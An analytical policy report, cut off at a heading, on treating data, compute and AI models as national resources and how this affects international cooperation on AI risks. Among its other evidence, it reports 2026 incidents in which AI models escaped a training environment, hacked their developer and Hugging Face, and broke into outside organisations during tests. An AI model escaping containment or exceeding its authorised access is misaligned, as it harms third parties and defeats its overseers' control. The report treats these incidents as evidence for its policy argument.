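# Treating data, compute and AI models as national resources: effects on international cooperation on AI risks

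## Resource nationalism, and how it came to be applied to data, compute and models

Resource nationalism is the practice of a state claiming control over a resource, and the first right to its benefits, on the grounds that the resource belongs to the nation. The term comes from disputes over oil and minerals, but governments now talk about data, compute and AI models in a similar way. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run these models. A trained model consists of numbers called model weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model.

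Some dangers of AI cross borders. For instance, a model that helps its user break into computer systems can do harm in countries that had no part in building it. States can reduce such dangers together by testing models jointly or warning each other of accidents, but only if they share some information and access. The question is whether treating data, compute and models as national resources makes states less willing or less able to do so.

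### Permanent sovereignty over natural resources

Scholars have never agreed on a definition of resource nationalism. Ostrowski (2023), in *The twilight of resource nationalism*, compares the definitions and traces the disagreement to a dispute between economists and their critics. Economists tend to define it from the oil company's perspective, as a state's effort to limit private foreign firms and take greater control of the resource. Development scholars describe a strategy for keeping more of the returns at home, and some geographers treat it chiefly as a discourse about territory, citizenship and identity. This report uses a separate term, resource framing, for discourse that describes data, compute or models as national strategic resources, whether or not a policy follows.

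Historians usually count three waves of resource nationalism: revolutionary states such as Mexico and the Soviet Union in the 1920s and 1930s, newly independent states in the 1960s and 1970s, and post-Soviet and South American governments in the 2000s and 2010s. The standard economic explanation is that high prices tempt governments to take more of the revenue, and that they can reopen the bargain because a company cannot move a well or a mine once it has paid for it. Ostrowski argues that this explanation neglects decolonisation, which drove the takeovers of the 1960s and 1970s. He also cites work by Kennedy and Tiede on oil cases from 1960 to 2006, which found little sign that prices caused nationalisation. He warns that the label "resource nationalism" makes different events look alike, a concern that is stronger when the label is applied to software.

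The legal basis for resource nationalism dates from the same period of decolonisation. In April 1952 Chile proposed, in the UN Commission on Human Rights, that the right of peoples to self-determination should include permanent sovereignty over their natural wealth and resources. After ten years of surveys and redrafting, the General Assembly adopted resolution 1803 on 14 December 1962 by 87 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions, according to the procedural history in the United Nations' *Permanent Sovereignty over Natural Resources*.

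Under the UN General Assembly's resolution *Permanent sovereignty over natural resources* (1962), a state may set the conditions on which anyone explores, develops or disposes of its resources. It may nationalise them for reasons of public utility, security or the national interest if it pays appropriate compensation, and it must keep in good faith the investment agreements it has freely made. Paragraph 6 makes respect for this sovereignty the basis of cooperation on economic development, and paragraph 7 states that violating it "hinders the development of international co-operation".

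Under the founding resolution, ownership is therefore a condition of cooperation, whereas many of today's critics see it as an obstacle. The resolution is good evidence of what 87 governments wanted in 1962, but rather weak evidence of what happened afterwards. The cooperation it covers is investment, trade, technical assistance and the exchange of scientific information, all for the benefit of developing countries. It does not cover joint action against a shared danger. It also applies only to natural wealth and resources, so a government that invokes the principle for data or chips is arguing by analogy.

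### The usual tools: Indonesian nickel

Indonesia has the world's largest known reserve of nickel, a metal used in stainless steel and electric-vehicle batteries, and since 2020 it has tried most of the tools that resource nationalists use. It began with a ban on nickel ore exports, in force since January 2020, and a rule that companies must process or purify the ore in Indonesia before shipping it, as the European Commission's *WTO panel rules against Indonesia's export limitations on raw materials* describes. The aim was to secure ore for investors, many of them from China and South Korea, who would build smelters and battery plants in Indonesia.

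The European Union had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in November 2019, before the ban took effect. According to a summary by the US trade representative's office (USTR), the complaint also covered export licences, requirements to sell domestically and an alleged subsidy. In late 2022 a WTO panel found that both the ban and the processing rule broke world trade rules. President Joko Widodo said losing was "okay" and ordered an appeal, according to Kontan's *WTO Backs EU in Nickel Dispute, Indonesia Plans Appeal*. Nobody was available to hear the appeal because WTO members could not agree on whom to appoint to the Appellate Body. The World Trade Scanner's *Indonesia Appeals Panel Report on Nickel Ore Case* concluded that the ruling therefore had no effect for the time being.

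At the G20 summit in Bali in November 2022, Indonesia's investment minister proposed to Canada a group of nickel producers modelled on OPEC, the organisation of oil exporters, as Mining Weekly's *Indonesia proposes to Canada setting up OPEC-like group for nickel* reported. Canada's trade minister responded politely, but a Canadian government source soon called membership "very unlikely", and one Canadian mining executive said the plan was a way for Indonesia to capture more value at home, according to Engineering News' *Canada 'very unlikely' to join OPEC-like group for nickel*. The two countries did not form a group, despite their shared interest in high prices.

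Indonesia has taken ownership more gently than the governments that nationalised resources in the 1970s. In June 2024 the state mining company MIND ID raised its stake in PT Vale Indonesia, a large nickel miner, from 20% to about 34%, becoming the biggest shareholder (MIND ID, 2024). It bought the shares, but the foreign owners had to sell because the government had made the sale a condition of extending the mine's licence to 2035. The state has also lowered its nickel ore quotas, from 379 million tons in 2025 to between 260 and 270 million in 2026, according to Mining Weekly's *Indonesian nickel miner group says 2026 production quota additions to be granted* (2026).

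The boldest step concerned other commodities. In May 2026 President Prabowo Subianto announced that a new state company would handle all exports of coal, palm oil and iron alloys. One Indonesian analyst called the move a "hostile takeover" in ABC News' *Indonesia tightens control over key commodities in major trade takeover* (2026). Herlina KD (2026) reported in *Danantara Sumberdaya to be Redefined as Export Intermediary Body in Revised Rules* that by 6 November the government had decided the company would monitor exports but would not be the sole exporter.

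### From oil to data

The comparison of data with oil began in business. In 2006 Clive Humby, a British mathematician, gave a speech titled "Data is the new oil" to an American advertisers' conference, according to *Data as a commodity*, by the UK data regulator, the ICO. His phrase was about the value of data and left open who owned it.

Governments later began to describe data as belonging to the nation. On 23 February 2019 India published a draft e-commerce policy subtitled "India's data for India's development". The draft called a country's data "a collective resource, a national asset, that the government holds in trust" and compared it to a mine or radio spectrum, according to Scroll.in's *Draft e-commerce policy says data is a national asset*.

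Such language draws on the complaint, known as data colonialism, that foreign technology companies collect data from people in poorer countries much as colonial powers took raw materials, and that the profits accumulate abroad. The argument has obvious force in formerly colonised countries, but it does not settle who should have the data instead. In *Submission in response to the draft e‑commerce policy*, Nayantara Ranganathan of the Internet Democracy Project, an Indian civil-society group, objected that the draft treated data as something to extract for a national development that it never specified. Her objection points to a weakness in the claim of national ownership, since people may still have their data extracted by domestic organisations instead of foreign ones.

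Others criticized the comparison on commercial grounds. In *Why Do People Still Think Data Is the New Oil?*, New granted that data is a crucial input to the economy but argued that the oil analogy encouraged ill-conceived limits on how businesses use it. The World Economic Forum's *You may have heard data is the new oil. It's not* (2018) went further, arguing that treating data like oil had already led some governments to hoard it behind borders. This causal claim is difficult to prove, since a government may want to keep data at home for reasons unrelated to the analogy, such as helping its police, tax office or domestic companies.

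### Compute as the new oil

The analogy is tighter for compute. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an undated essay from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that discusses events of early 2025, gives the fullest version. It calls compute "scarce, controllable, concentrated, and highly economically and militarily useful", as oil and steel capacity were in the past. As evidence of scarcity, it notes that a leading Nvidia chip cost three times as much, after inflation, as one did five years earlier. For concentration, it cites estimates that the United States held about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The supply chain is even more concentrated, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. On control, the essay compares the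 present US export controls on chips to the American oil embargo against Japan in 1941. Export controls require a government licence before a technology may go to foreign countries or foreign nationals.

IAPS also responds to the objection that scarcity has made Chinese companies more inventive. It argues that if having less compute were an advantage, countries would put tariffs on AI chips, but instead they make deals to import them. This shows that compute is valuable, but not that controlling it achieves what the controlling state hopes for.

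The analogy is weakest on territory. Oil lies within a country's borders, but companies in several countries contribute to making an AI chip, so no country can claim it as a natural resource. The politics are also reversed. In the 1970s, producing states took control from Western multinationals, while the US government now restricts what compute its own companies may sell abroad.

Writers can use the comparison with oil to argue for more than restriction, because the history of oil includes a good deal of organised trade as well as embargoes. In *Digital oil*, Russell and McGravey (2025) prefer the oil comparison to the more common one with nuclear technology, and they use it to propose that international bodies oversee trade in the raw materials for chips.

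### Models and sovereign AI

Statements about models came later and are more defensive. Singapore's government launched a family of large language models (LLMs) for Southeast Asia in 2023, citing a "strategic need to develop sovereign capabilities in LLMs". Australia's national science agency warned that foreign models might be "made too costly, inaccessible or abruptly changed in some way". *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) quotes both as examples of sovereign AI, a state's effort to secure control over the AI it depends on, including models, data, chips, energy and skills. These governments feared losing access to a resource that someone else controlled. The fear became more concrete in June 2026, when the US government issued an order on access to frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

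By September 2026 this language was common. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) described access to and control over AI as "a strategic national objective". It counted more than 60 countries with a national AI strategy, though only a handful had invested in sovereign compute. It also found no global consensus on what AI sovereignty entails.

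### Framing, claim and policy

A government can frame a resource as national, assert a legal claim to own or control it, or adopt a policy of withholding it from foreigners. It can do any of these without the others, and part of the confusion comes from treating them as one.

India's draft combined a framing, a claim and a policy. It framed data as a mine and claimed that "India and its citizens have a sovereign right to their data". It also proposed barring retailers from giving foreign businesses access to data, even where the user had consented, according to the World Economic Forum's *India wants exclusive rights to the tonnes of data lying with e-commerce* (2019).

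Sovereignty language does not always lead to restricted access. Singapore spoke of sovereignty but released its models openly and invited foreign governments to collaborate. All seven of the national model projects that Chavez compared were open or meant to be. States can also restrict access without claiming ownership. American chip controls withhold a great deal, and the US government does not need to own any chips to enforce them. Official speeches are therefore poor evidence of harm to cooperation. Showing that resource framing does damage requires tracing how it led a state to refuse specific information or access.

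### What cooperation on risks needs to cross a border

Cooperation on AI risks means states working together to reduce shared dangers from AI. It takes five main forms, which differ in what they require of data, compute and models.

| Form of cooperation | What has to cross a border | What can stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing evidence | Data: findings, test methods, sometimes the records behind them | Weights and chips |
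| Joint testing | Access to a model, by remote connection or, for some deeper tests, through a copy of the weights | Chips and usually the training data |
| Incident reporting | Data about what went wrong, which may include users' records or company secrets | Weights and chips |
| Common standards | Documents, definitions and reference tests | Nearly everything else |
| Agreed limits with verification | Information about compute: where the chips are, who runs them and for what; perhaps inspectors | The chips and the weights |

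An export ban on nickel ore stops the trade in ore, because the ore is what the buyer wants. Cooperation on AI risks, by contrast, rarely requires the resource to change hands. A state could own every chip and model on its territory and still take part in all five forms of cooperation. A state could also classify its test results and refuse to cooperate in any of these ways without claiming to own anything.

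Joint testing is the hardest case. Government safety institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do much of this testing of advanced AI models. Testers can learn a lot by questioning a model over a remote connection, but some tests involve examining its internal workings or retraining it, which is simplest with a copy of the weights. A copy also gives the recipient all of the model's capabilities, so a government that regards the model as a national asset has reason to refuse. Test evidence can also be sensitive, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help the next person who tried to make one.

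Economists call a good rival if using it leaves less for others, as with fish, and non-rival if it does not, as with a research finding. A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. Oil is both rival and excludable, whereas a test result is non-rival and stays within a country only if someone keeps it secret.

There are three competing views on how national claims to data, compute and models affect cooperation on AI risks. The first is that claims of ownership obstruct cooperation, because they give governments a reason and a legal means to withhold the data and access that joint work needs. The second, in the spirit of the 1962 resolution, is that states cooperate more readily once they are secure in what they control and have something to bargain with. The third is that rivalry between states, above all between the United States and China, decides how far they will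 cooperate, whether or not they call these things national resources.

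## The view that national ownership claims obstruct cooperation on risks

Three writers make most of the case that national claims to AI damage cooperation. In *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, an essay for the legal website Lawfare, Frazier (2025) objects to governments seeking complete domestic control over AI. In *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, Aaronson (2025) examines policies that favour a country's own AI companies over foreign ones. Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at the British defence think tank RUSI, writes about access to frontier models in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), giving her own views rather than the institute's.

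Together, the three writers argue that a government that calls an asset strategic starts to withhold it. Decisions about the asset then pass to security officials, who count a rival's gain as their own country's loss. Countries that lose access build their own systems or retaliate, and governments come to worry so much about depending on foreigners that they neglect the dangers of AI itself. None of the three writes mainly about states sharing safety evidence, so parts of this argument are inferred from trade and defence.

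### Withholding a strategic asset

Frazier distinguishes weak AI sovereignty, in which trusted allies may control part of what a country needs for AI, from strong sovereignty, in which all of it is domestic. Most countries have accepted the weak version and rely on American chips or Chinese open models. He expects this to change because any dependence on foreigners looks more dangerous as AI matters more to national power. His main example is a rule from the end of the Biden administration that gave 18 countries nearly unrestricted access to American AI chips, capped sales to most others and in effect barred 25 adversaries.

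Aaronson calls some of these measures "beggar-thy-neighbour", a 1930s term for policies that benefit one country at the expense of others. The United States has restricted China's access to chips, data and capital, and she can think of no other case in which one country denied another so many inputs to a product. In her view, governments that call data or AI sovereign are in effect saying that "the benefits of data and AI should only accrue within their borders".

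That is too strong as a generalization, as Singapore's open models show. Aaronson's own evidence also complicates the link between claiming resources and withholding them. She notes that most countries have not adopted AI nationalist policies, and that the governments most vocal about data sovereignty, such as India and South Africa, are mostly different from those pursuing AI nationalism, such as the United States and China. The European Union does both.

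Trade restrictions also do not necessarily obstruct cooperation on risks. A ban on selling chips, for example, does not stop laboratories from sharing safety findings. In *Avoiding an AI race that nobody wins*, Ashton-Hart (2025) comes closer to addressing a risk. He argues that national "sovereign data" rules hinder the pooling of data from many cultures, and that such pooling could make models less biased, but he does not name a project that these rules have stopped.

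The most direct evidence comes from September 2026, when Anthropic released a model, Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to the UK's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as a first. Later that month, the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British testers saw them, "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The stated reason for delaying a safety test was therefore a national claim.

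### Decisions move to security officials

Hurel calls the next step securitisation. An issue is recast as a threat so urgent that a smaller group of decision-makers handles it outside ordinary politics, with less debate, disclosure and oversight. She sees signs of this in the UK renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in the June 2026 order that cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models.

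Her most telling example is an executive order from earlier that month, which provides for the US government to preview certain new models before any other organisation or country. The arrangement is nominally voluntary, and a classified threshold determines which models qualify. The EU's AI Act also lets officials demand access to models, but it sets out those powers publicly and allows independent experts to carry out the evaluations. A foreign safety institute cannot easily plan joint testing around a threshold it is not allowed to know. Hurel accepts that frontier models warrant some attention from security agencies, but she objects to a few people deciding who gets access on terms that nobody outside can examine or challenge.

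Securitisation may also change how officials think. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that security framing turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into "binary questions of national survival". An official who sees the choice that way is unlikely to judge a joint testing programme by its ordinary benefits and drawbacks.

Still, security officials do sometimes cooperate with rivals. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). More recently, former US officials argued that AI safety talks with China serve American security by giving the United States insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue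 serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Whether security officials share a finding depends largely on how much they mind a rival benefiting from it.

### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

The political scientist Joseph Grieco gave the classic account of this problem in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). No world government protects states from each other, so they worry about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival. Grieco concluded that a state may refuse an arrangement that would make it much better off because it expects its partner to gain even more.

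Suppose a government has discovered a way to stop AI models from helping their users make weapons. Sharing the finding is worth 3 to the government, because its rival's systems become safer, and it gives the rival a gain of 5. A government that cared only about its own payoff would share. Now suppose that it subtracts *k* times the rival's gain, where *k* measures how much it minds the rival doing well. The value of sharing becomes:

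3 − 5*k*

The value of sharing is positive only if *k* is below 0.6. At *k* = 0.4 sharing is worth 1, so the government shares the finding. At *k* = 0.8 sharing is worth −1, so the government withholds the same finding, giving up a benefit of 3 to deny its rival a benefit of 5.

Grieco's own formula is slightly different. As Lieshout (1992) sets it out in *Neo-institutional realism*, the state subtracts *k* times the gap between the two payoffs from its own payoff, which here gives 3 − 2*k* and a cutoff of 1.5. Both versions lead to the same decisions, because a weight of *k* on the gap is equivalent to a weight of *k*/(1 + *k*) on the rival's whole gain. A cutoff of 1.5 on the gap therefore corresponds to a cutoff of 1.5/2.5, or 0.6, on the rival's gain.

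In the simpler version, the cutoff is always the sharer's gain divided by the rival's. If the danger were worse, and sharing were worth 6 to the government instead of 3, it would share at any *k* below 1.2. In a related criticism, Lieshout accuses Grieco of neglecting what happens if states do not cooperate. A state may hate that an ally will gain far more from an alliance but still join if the alternative is certain destruction. Relative gains should therefore obstruct cooperation on AI less as governments take the dangers more seriously.

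People who think ownership claims obstruct cooperation believe that calling an asset strategic raises *k*, and plenty of the language used about AI suggests this. Aaronson writes that AI nationalists see AI development as a zero-sum game that only one player can win. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes sovereignty as a strategic advantage over nations that have less of it. President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a post quoted in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). In a contest where only the difference between the players matters, *k* equals 1, and a government would keep the finding in the example secret.

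This is the least well-supported step in the argument. Frazier, Aaronson and Hurel do not measure anything like *k*, and a government might adopt strategic language because it already feared its rival. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) traced states' concern for relative gains to the constraints they face. If Powell is right, new vocabulary would change little unless it also changed what rivals could do to each other. Experiments that vary how AI is described to people could help separate the two explanations.

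### How excluded countries respond

Frazier fears a "self-fulfilling prophecy" in which more countries seek sovereignty to protect themselves, cooperation declines, and they create the hostile environment they wanted protection from. Hurel argues that the June order encouraged allies to seek sovereignty by showing them that they could lose access to a frontier model overnight. She points to a European Commission package on technological sovereignty and to a British industry group, including BAE Systems and Thales UK, that plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". She expects poorer countries to rely more on open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Many of these are Chinese, and even Singapore's national programme has built on Alibaba's Qwen models.

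China has retaliated as well. In 2022, the year the United States began its controls on advanced chips, China issued Document 79, a directive requiring state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace their foreign software by 2027 and report their progress every quarter, according to Aaronson.

These responses indirectly make cooperation on risks harder. With more frontier developers, any agreement has to cover more governments, and no government can recall an open-weights model after people have copied it. But neither Document 79 nor the European package withholds safety information. Excluded countries would do more direct damage if they retaliated by refusing to share evidence of danger, as Indonesia once did with bird flu samples. So far they have mostly complained. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), for instance, objects that "small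 cliques" are setting exclusive access standards and eroding multilateral cooperation.

### Dependence displaces danger

On this view, national ownership claims also draw attention away from risks. Frazier contrasts the AI summits in the UK and South Korea, which emphasised safety and global governance, with the one in Paris in February 2025. There, French officials devoted much of their effort to promoting Mistral, a French AI company, and attracting investors. Aaronson notes that the US vice president, JD Vance, told the same summit that policymakers worried too much about risk and should turn to opportunity. Hurel sees a similar problem in security policy, where arguments about who may use the newest models can distract governments from basic protections against phishing and weak authentication.

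The Paris summit is a weak test, however, because a host country has commercial reasons to promote its own companies whatever its views on sovereignty. Accidents can also put risk back on the agenda. The German Marshall Fund article describes how OpenAI models broke out of their training environment in July 2026 and hacked OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Other models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot, later acted outside the limits of safety tests. By September, the leaders of several American AI companies were calling for slower development, although Trump rejected the idea.

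### Objection: there are more than two states

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) agreed that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but showed that they matter much less among several. To illustrate with the example above, suppose the government compares itself with the average of ten other countries and shares its finding with one of them. That country gains 5, which raises the average by 0.5. Sharing is now worth 3 − 0.5*k* to the government, so it shares at any *k* below 6.

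In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal responded with a further proof. *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (Mosher, 2003) showed that concerns about relative gains can still inhibit cooperation as the number of states grows, if states care about percentage gains and the growth comes from existing states breaking up.

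Snidal himself offers a better reply for AI, allowing that relative gains may still shape the pattern of cooperation when a few states are central. The United States and China dominate AI supercomputing, so their relationship is fairly close to the two-state case, unlike relations between Britain, Japan and Singapore. This supports a narrower claim than Frazier's, that strategic framing should harm cooperation most between the United States and China, and rather little among the many countries with no prospect of leading in AI.

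### Objection: withholding can make people safer

A government may also have good reason to keep something secret, such as the weights of a model that could help someone attack a power grid. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a body of work that treats AI somewhat like nuclear material and recommends securing compute and model weights against rogue actors. Suppose the finding in the example also reveals how to bypass a safeguard, and the expected harm from a leak is 4. Even if the government ignores its rival (*k* = 0), sharing is then worth 3 − 4 = −1 to it, so it should refuse.

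Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks when rivals work together on AI safety. The work might advance dangerous capabilities overall, help the rival more than one's own side, expose secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm, such as by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. Some safety techniques, such as training on human feedback, also make models more capable. Studying how AI might attack a country's infrastructure could require that country to tell its rival how the infrastructure works.

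The danger depends heavily on what rivals cooperate on, though. Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on shared protocols and ways to verify claims about AI systems than on joint evaluations or shared infrastructure. Rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident without revealing much. They could also develop common standards for protecting model weights while keeping the weights and their own security measures secret.

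Critics of ownership claims can reasonably reply that a good reason to lock up model weights does not justify withholding an incident report, even though both can be labelled "strategic". Frazier proposes that states share by default and justify each restriction, with exceptions for security and wider access for countries that accept more transparency. Hurel likewise sees reasonable arguments for giving some users more access than others, provided that the criteria are public. Critics who reply this way concede, however, that the harm comes from indiscriminate withholding and not from the ownership claim itself.

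### What would count against the view

If ownership claims obstruct cooperation, governments that make them should share less safety evidence than similar governments that do not, and their refusals to share should come after the claims. Two states sharing more evidence while both strengthened their claims would count against the view, as would their refusing to share before either had made any claims.

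Events in 2026 offer some evidence of this kind. Chow reported that the United States and China agreed in May to hold talks on AI safety. Their September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but US officials had announced plans for a line to report AI incidents (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). In October, Washington reportedly withdrew its request that American developers not give British testers access to new models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*). The developers' nationality had not changed since September, so a claim of nationality evidently does not determine what a government will share.

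The incident line would be a harder test, because it involves the two states for which relative gains should matter most. In mid-November, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If the two governments used the line to exchange prompt warnings about their own models while still treating those models as strategic assets, that would be strong evidence against the view.

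## The view that national control makes cooperation possible

Supporters of national control start from the 1962 resolution's premise that states cooperate more readily once they are secure in what they own. They can argue that clear ownership lets states bargain, and that a state controlling something others want is listened to and has something to trade. They can also argue that a government can promise limits on AI only if it has authority over the developers and data centres involved. Most of these writers care mainly about keeping access to frontier models, so whether the same bargaining power would make anyone safer is a separate question.

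### Coase's argument, applied to states

The economist Ronald Coase argued for bargaining over clear rights in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), using the example of cattle that stray onto a neighbour's farm and destroy crops. In Galiani's numerical version, in *AI at Your Side*, each steer sells for $300 and does $100 of damage. The rancher's fourth steer costs $250 to raise, so it earns him $50. If he has to pay for the damage, he gives up that steer, because keeping it would lose him $50. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer can offer him $75 to give it up, leaving both $25 better off. Either way, the rancher ends up with three steers, and the legal rule determines only who pays.

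The result depends on clear rights and on the two parties being able to reach and enforce a deal at no cost. Suppose a company in one country wants to release a risky model early, and a second country expects cyberattacks as a result. The second country's government could offer the first something of value to delay the release, but the offer makes sense only if the first government can make the company wait.

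Coase's conditions hold only partly between states. Rights are clearest for chips and data centres, which sit in a known place, and least clear for data, which India has claimed even when foreign companies hold it. The main question is liability, which ownership does not settle. In Coase's example, everyone knows who owns the cattle and the farm, but the law still has to settle whether the rancher is liable for the damage. States have not agreed whether a country whose AI models harm others owes them anything. Without liability, the endangered country has to pay the other country to reduce the danger, which rewards governments for tolerating dangerous projects.

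Bargaining is fairly easy between two governments but hard among many, since each would prefer the others to provide the safety that benefits everyone. Enforcing agreements is even harder. Indonesia lost its nickel case at the WTO, but the ruling had no immediate effect. In *The demand for international regimes*, Keohane (1982) argued that states create shared rules and institutions partly because these provide information and make agreements easier to reach. A joint testing programme could do both for AI. National ownership would then be at most a starting point, because states would still have to build many of the rules and institutions that make bargaining work.

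### Something to trade

*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies that adopt American or Chinese models become dependent on a supplier that can restrict the service or withhold the best versions. Those that limit their use of foreign models risk falling behind economically and militarily. A country that has something the supplier needs is in a better position.

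In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, the legal scholar Luca Belli (2026) argues that sovereignty begins with agency, the ability to make choices that matter, such as switching suppliers, setting conditions for them and helping to write international rules. He rejects self-sufficiency as a goal because few countries could achieve it. In his account, agency depends on interoperability, meaning common standards that let a country replace one supplier's system with another's, and on openness, meaning code and infrastructure that others can inspect and reuse. But he warns that a country without people who can modify open technology remains dependent.

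Belli argues that partnerships do not diminish sovereignty and often give countries the bargaining power they need to keep it. His proposals would help with AI risks mainly through standards. If several countries required audits of high-risk systems and used compatible methods, their safety institutes could compare results more easily. He admits that the hard part is sustaining cooperation between competing countries with unequal capabilities.

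Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes a more concrete plan called modular sovereignty. Japan, South Korea and European countries would pool the work that needs scale, such as large training runs, computing infrastructure and testing, and each would keep control of how it used the results. Countries and companies would gain rights to the shared infrastructure by contributing money, technology, energy, data or market access. Major allocations would need a supermajority, so that no single member could dominate or block a decision.

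These countries also make things that American AI depends on, including lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory. Brookings advises them not to use this as a threat, and treats mutual dependence as a reason for all sides to show restraint. The plan's main purpose is industrial, but several safety institutes could examine the shared models without first asking Washington.

Countries can also trade expertise. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed the partnership between their safety institutes, with a focus on sharing information about frontier AI risks and exploring coordinated evaluations, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Both had built their own institutes, as supporters of national control would recommend, but as close allies they might have cooperated anyway. A poorer country may be able to bargain only by withholding something.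 Indonesia withheld bird flu samples, and this helped to prompt a scheme for sharing vaccines.

### Promises that a government can keep

A government that has no authority over a data centre's operator cannot credibly promise that the centre will stay within an agreed limit. It also cannot offer foreign inspectors entry to a site that its own officials cannot enter. The same reasoning applies at sea, where exclusive economic zones give coastal states authority over fishing near their shores.

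A country can pay for infrastructure without fully controlling it. Canada has committed $2 billion to sovereign AI infrastructure, but American cloud providers subject to US law still run key facilities, according to Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend*. If Canada agreed to limits that conflicted with an American order, those companies would have to choose which government to obey.

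The US government's June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that it has such authority. Allies resented that power, but the government would need it to enforce an international limit on dangerous models. It can use the power without owning the models, just as it can control chips without owning them. This argument therefore supports regulatory authority over AI companies, not a claim to their models as a national resource.

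Authority over a company also does not guarantee control over its models. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) recounts that after OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July, Anthropic reviewed its own cyber evaluations and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations. A government that had promised to prevent such intrusions would have broken its promise without knowing, so it would need monitoring as well as legal powers.

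### Assured access in return for safety commitments

The most developed version of the bargaining argument is in *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance. It suggests that the United States could offer countries without frontier developers assured access to frontier AI in return for safety and security commitments.

Leicht, in *Cut Off*, works out how a country might secure the access. It would offer American companies favourable terms for building data centres, such as cheap electricity, and receive a contractual guarantee of frontier models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he set the standard as access at least equal to that of American commercial customers. The safety commitments are less developed, but they could include protecting model weights from theft, testing models before use and reporting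 incidents. The full exchange would involve four promises:

| Promise | What makes it credible | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The host country supplies sites and power | It wants the models that the data centres support | It raises the price once the company has built |
| The company supplies frontier models | The host can cut the power and leave the company with an idle data centre | The company runs short of chips and serves other customers first |
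| The US government allows the access | American companies would lobby against losing their investment | Officials block access on security grounds |
| The host country keeps its safety commitments | It could lose access if it broke them | It signs but does not enforce them, or nobody checks |

A company cannot move a data centre once it has built it, just as it cannot move an oil well. That gives the host country leverage, but it may also deter investors. Leicht accepts that the host would have to offer terms good enough to make up for the risk.

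The more firmly the United States guarantees access, the less it can use the threat of withdrawal to enforce the safety commitments. An agreement would have to specify which breaches could end access and who would judge them.

The closest attempt at such an arrangement came at the G7 summit in France in June 2026, days after the American order. Reuters' *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026) reports that leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, and also pledged closer coordination on the risks of frontier AI. According to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), the partners could be countries or companies, and the scheme would help G7 members strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China. Neither report describes safety commitments as a condition of joining.

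Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey raise the more basic problem that access gives a country no say in how developers train a model, who oversees it or how fast development proceeds. They prefer that mid-sized economies build frontier models together, partly because new techniques let data centres in different countries work on the same training run. They concede that a partnership would not favour safety by default, and that Europe has only about a tenth of the United States' operational AI compute.

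### The International Energy Agency

Oil importers have faced a similar problem. After the oil shock of 1973, industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose members hold emergency reserves and commit to act together when supplies are disrupted. Just Security credits the agency with making energy supplies more secure without requiring countries to be self-sufficient, and calls for similar agreements on access to AI. The comparison lends some support to national control, since members can promise to release oil together only because they hold reserves.

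Leicht points out in *Import Imperatives* that importers cannot stockpile AI capability as they can oil. Running a model takes compute every time someone uses it, so a country that relies on foreign data centres can lose its supply at once. Brookings suggests keeping stocks of advanced chips and using open-weights models as a fallback. These would help, but open models usually lag behind the frontier, and a stored model becomes less useful for cyber defence as attackers obtain better ones.

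The IEA's emergency system also protects its members only from losing oil, not from the harm of burning it. An AI agreement modelled on that system could guarantee access to models without making them safer. IEA members' commitment to act together is more relevant to AI risks. Governments could agree in advance, for example, to share defensive tools and technical staff during a major cyberattack.

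### Unequal bargaining power

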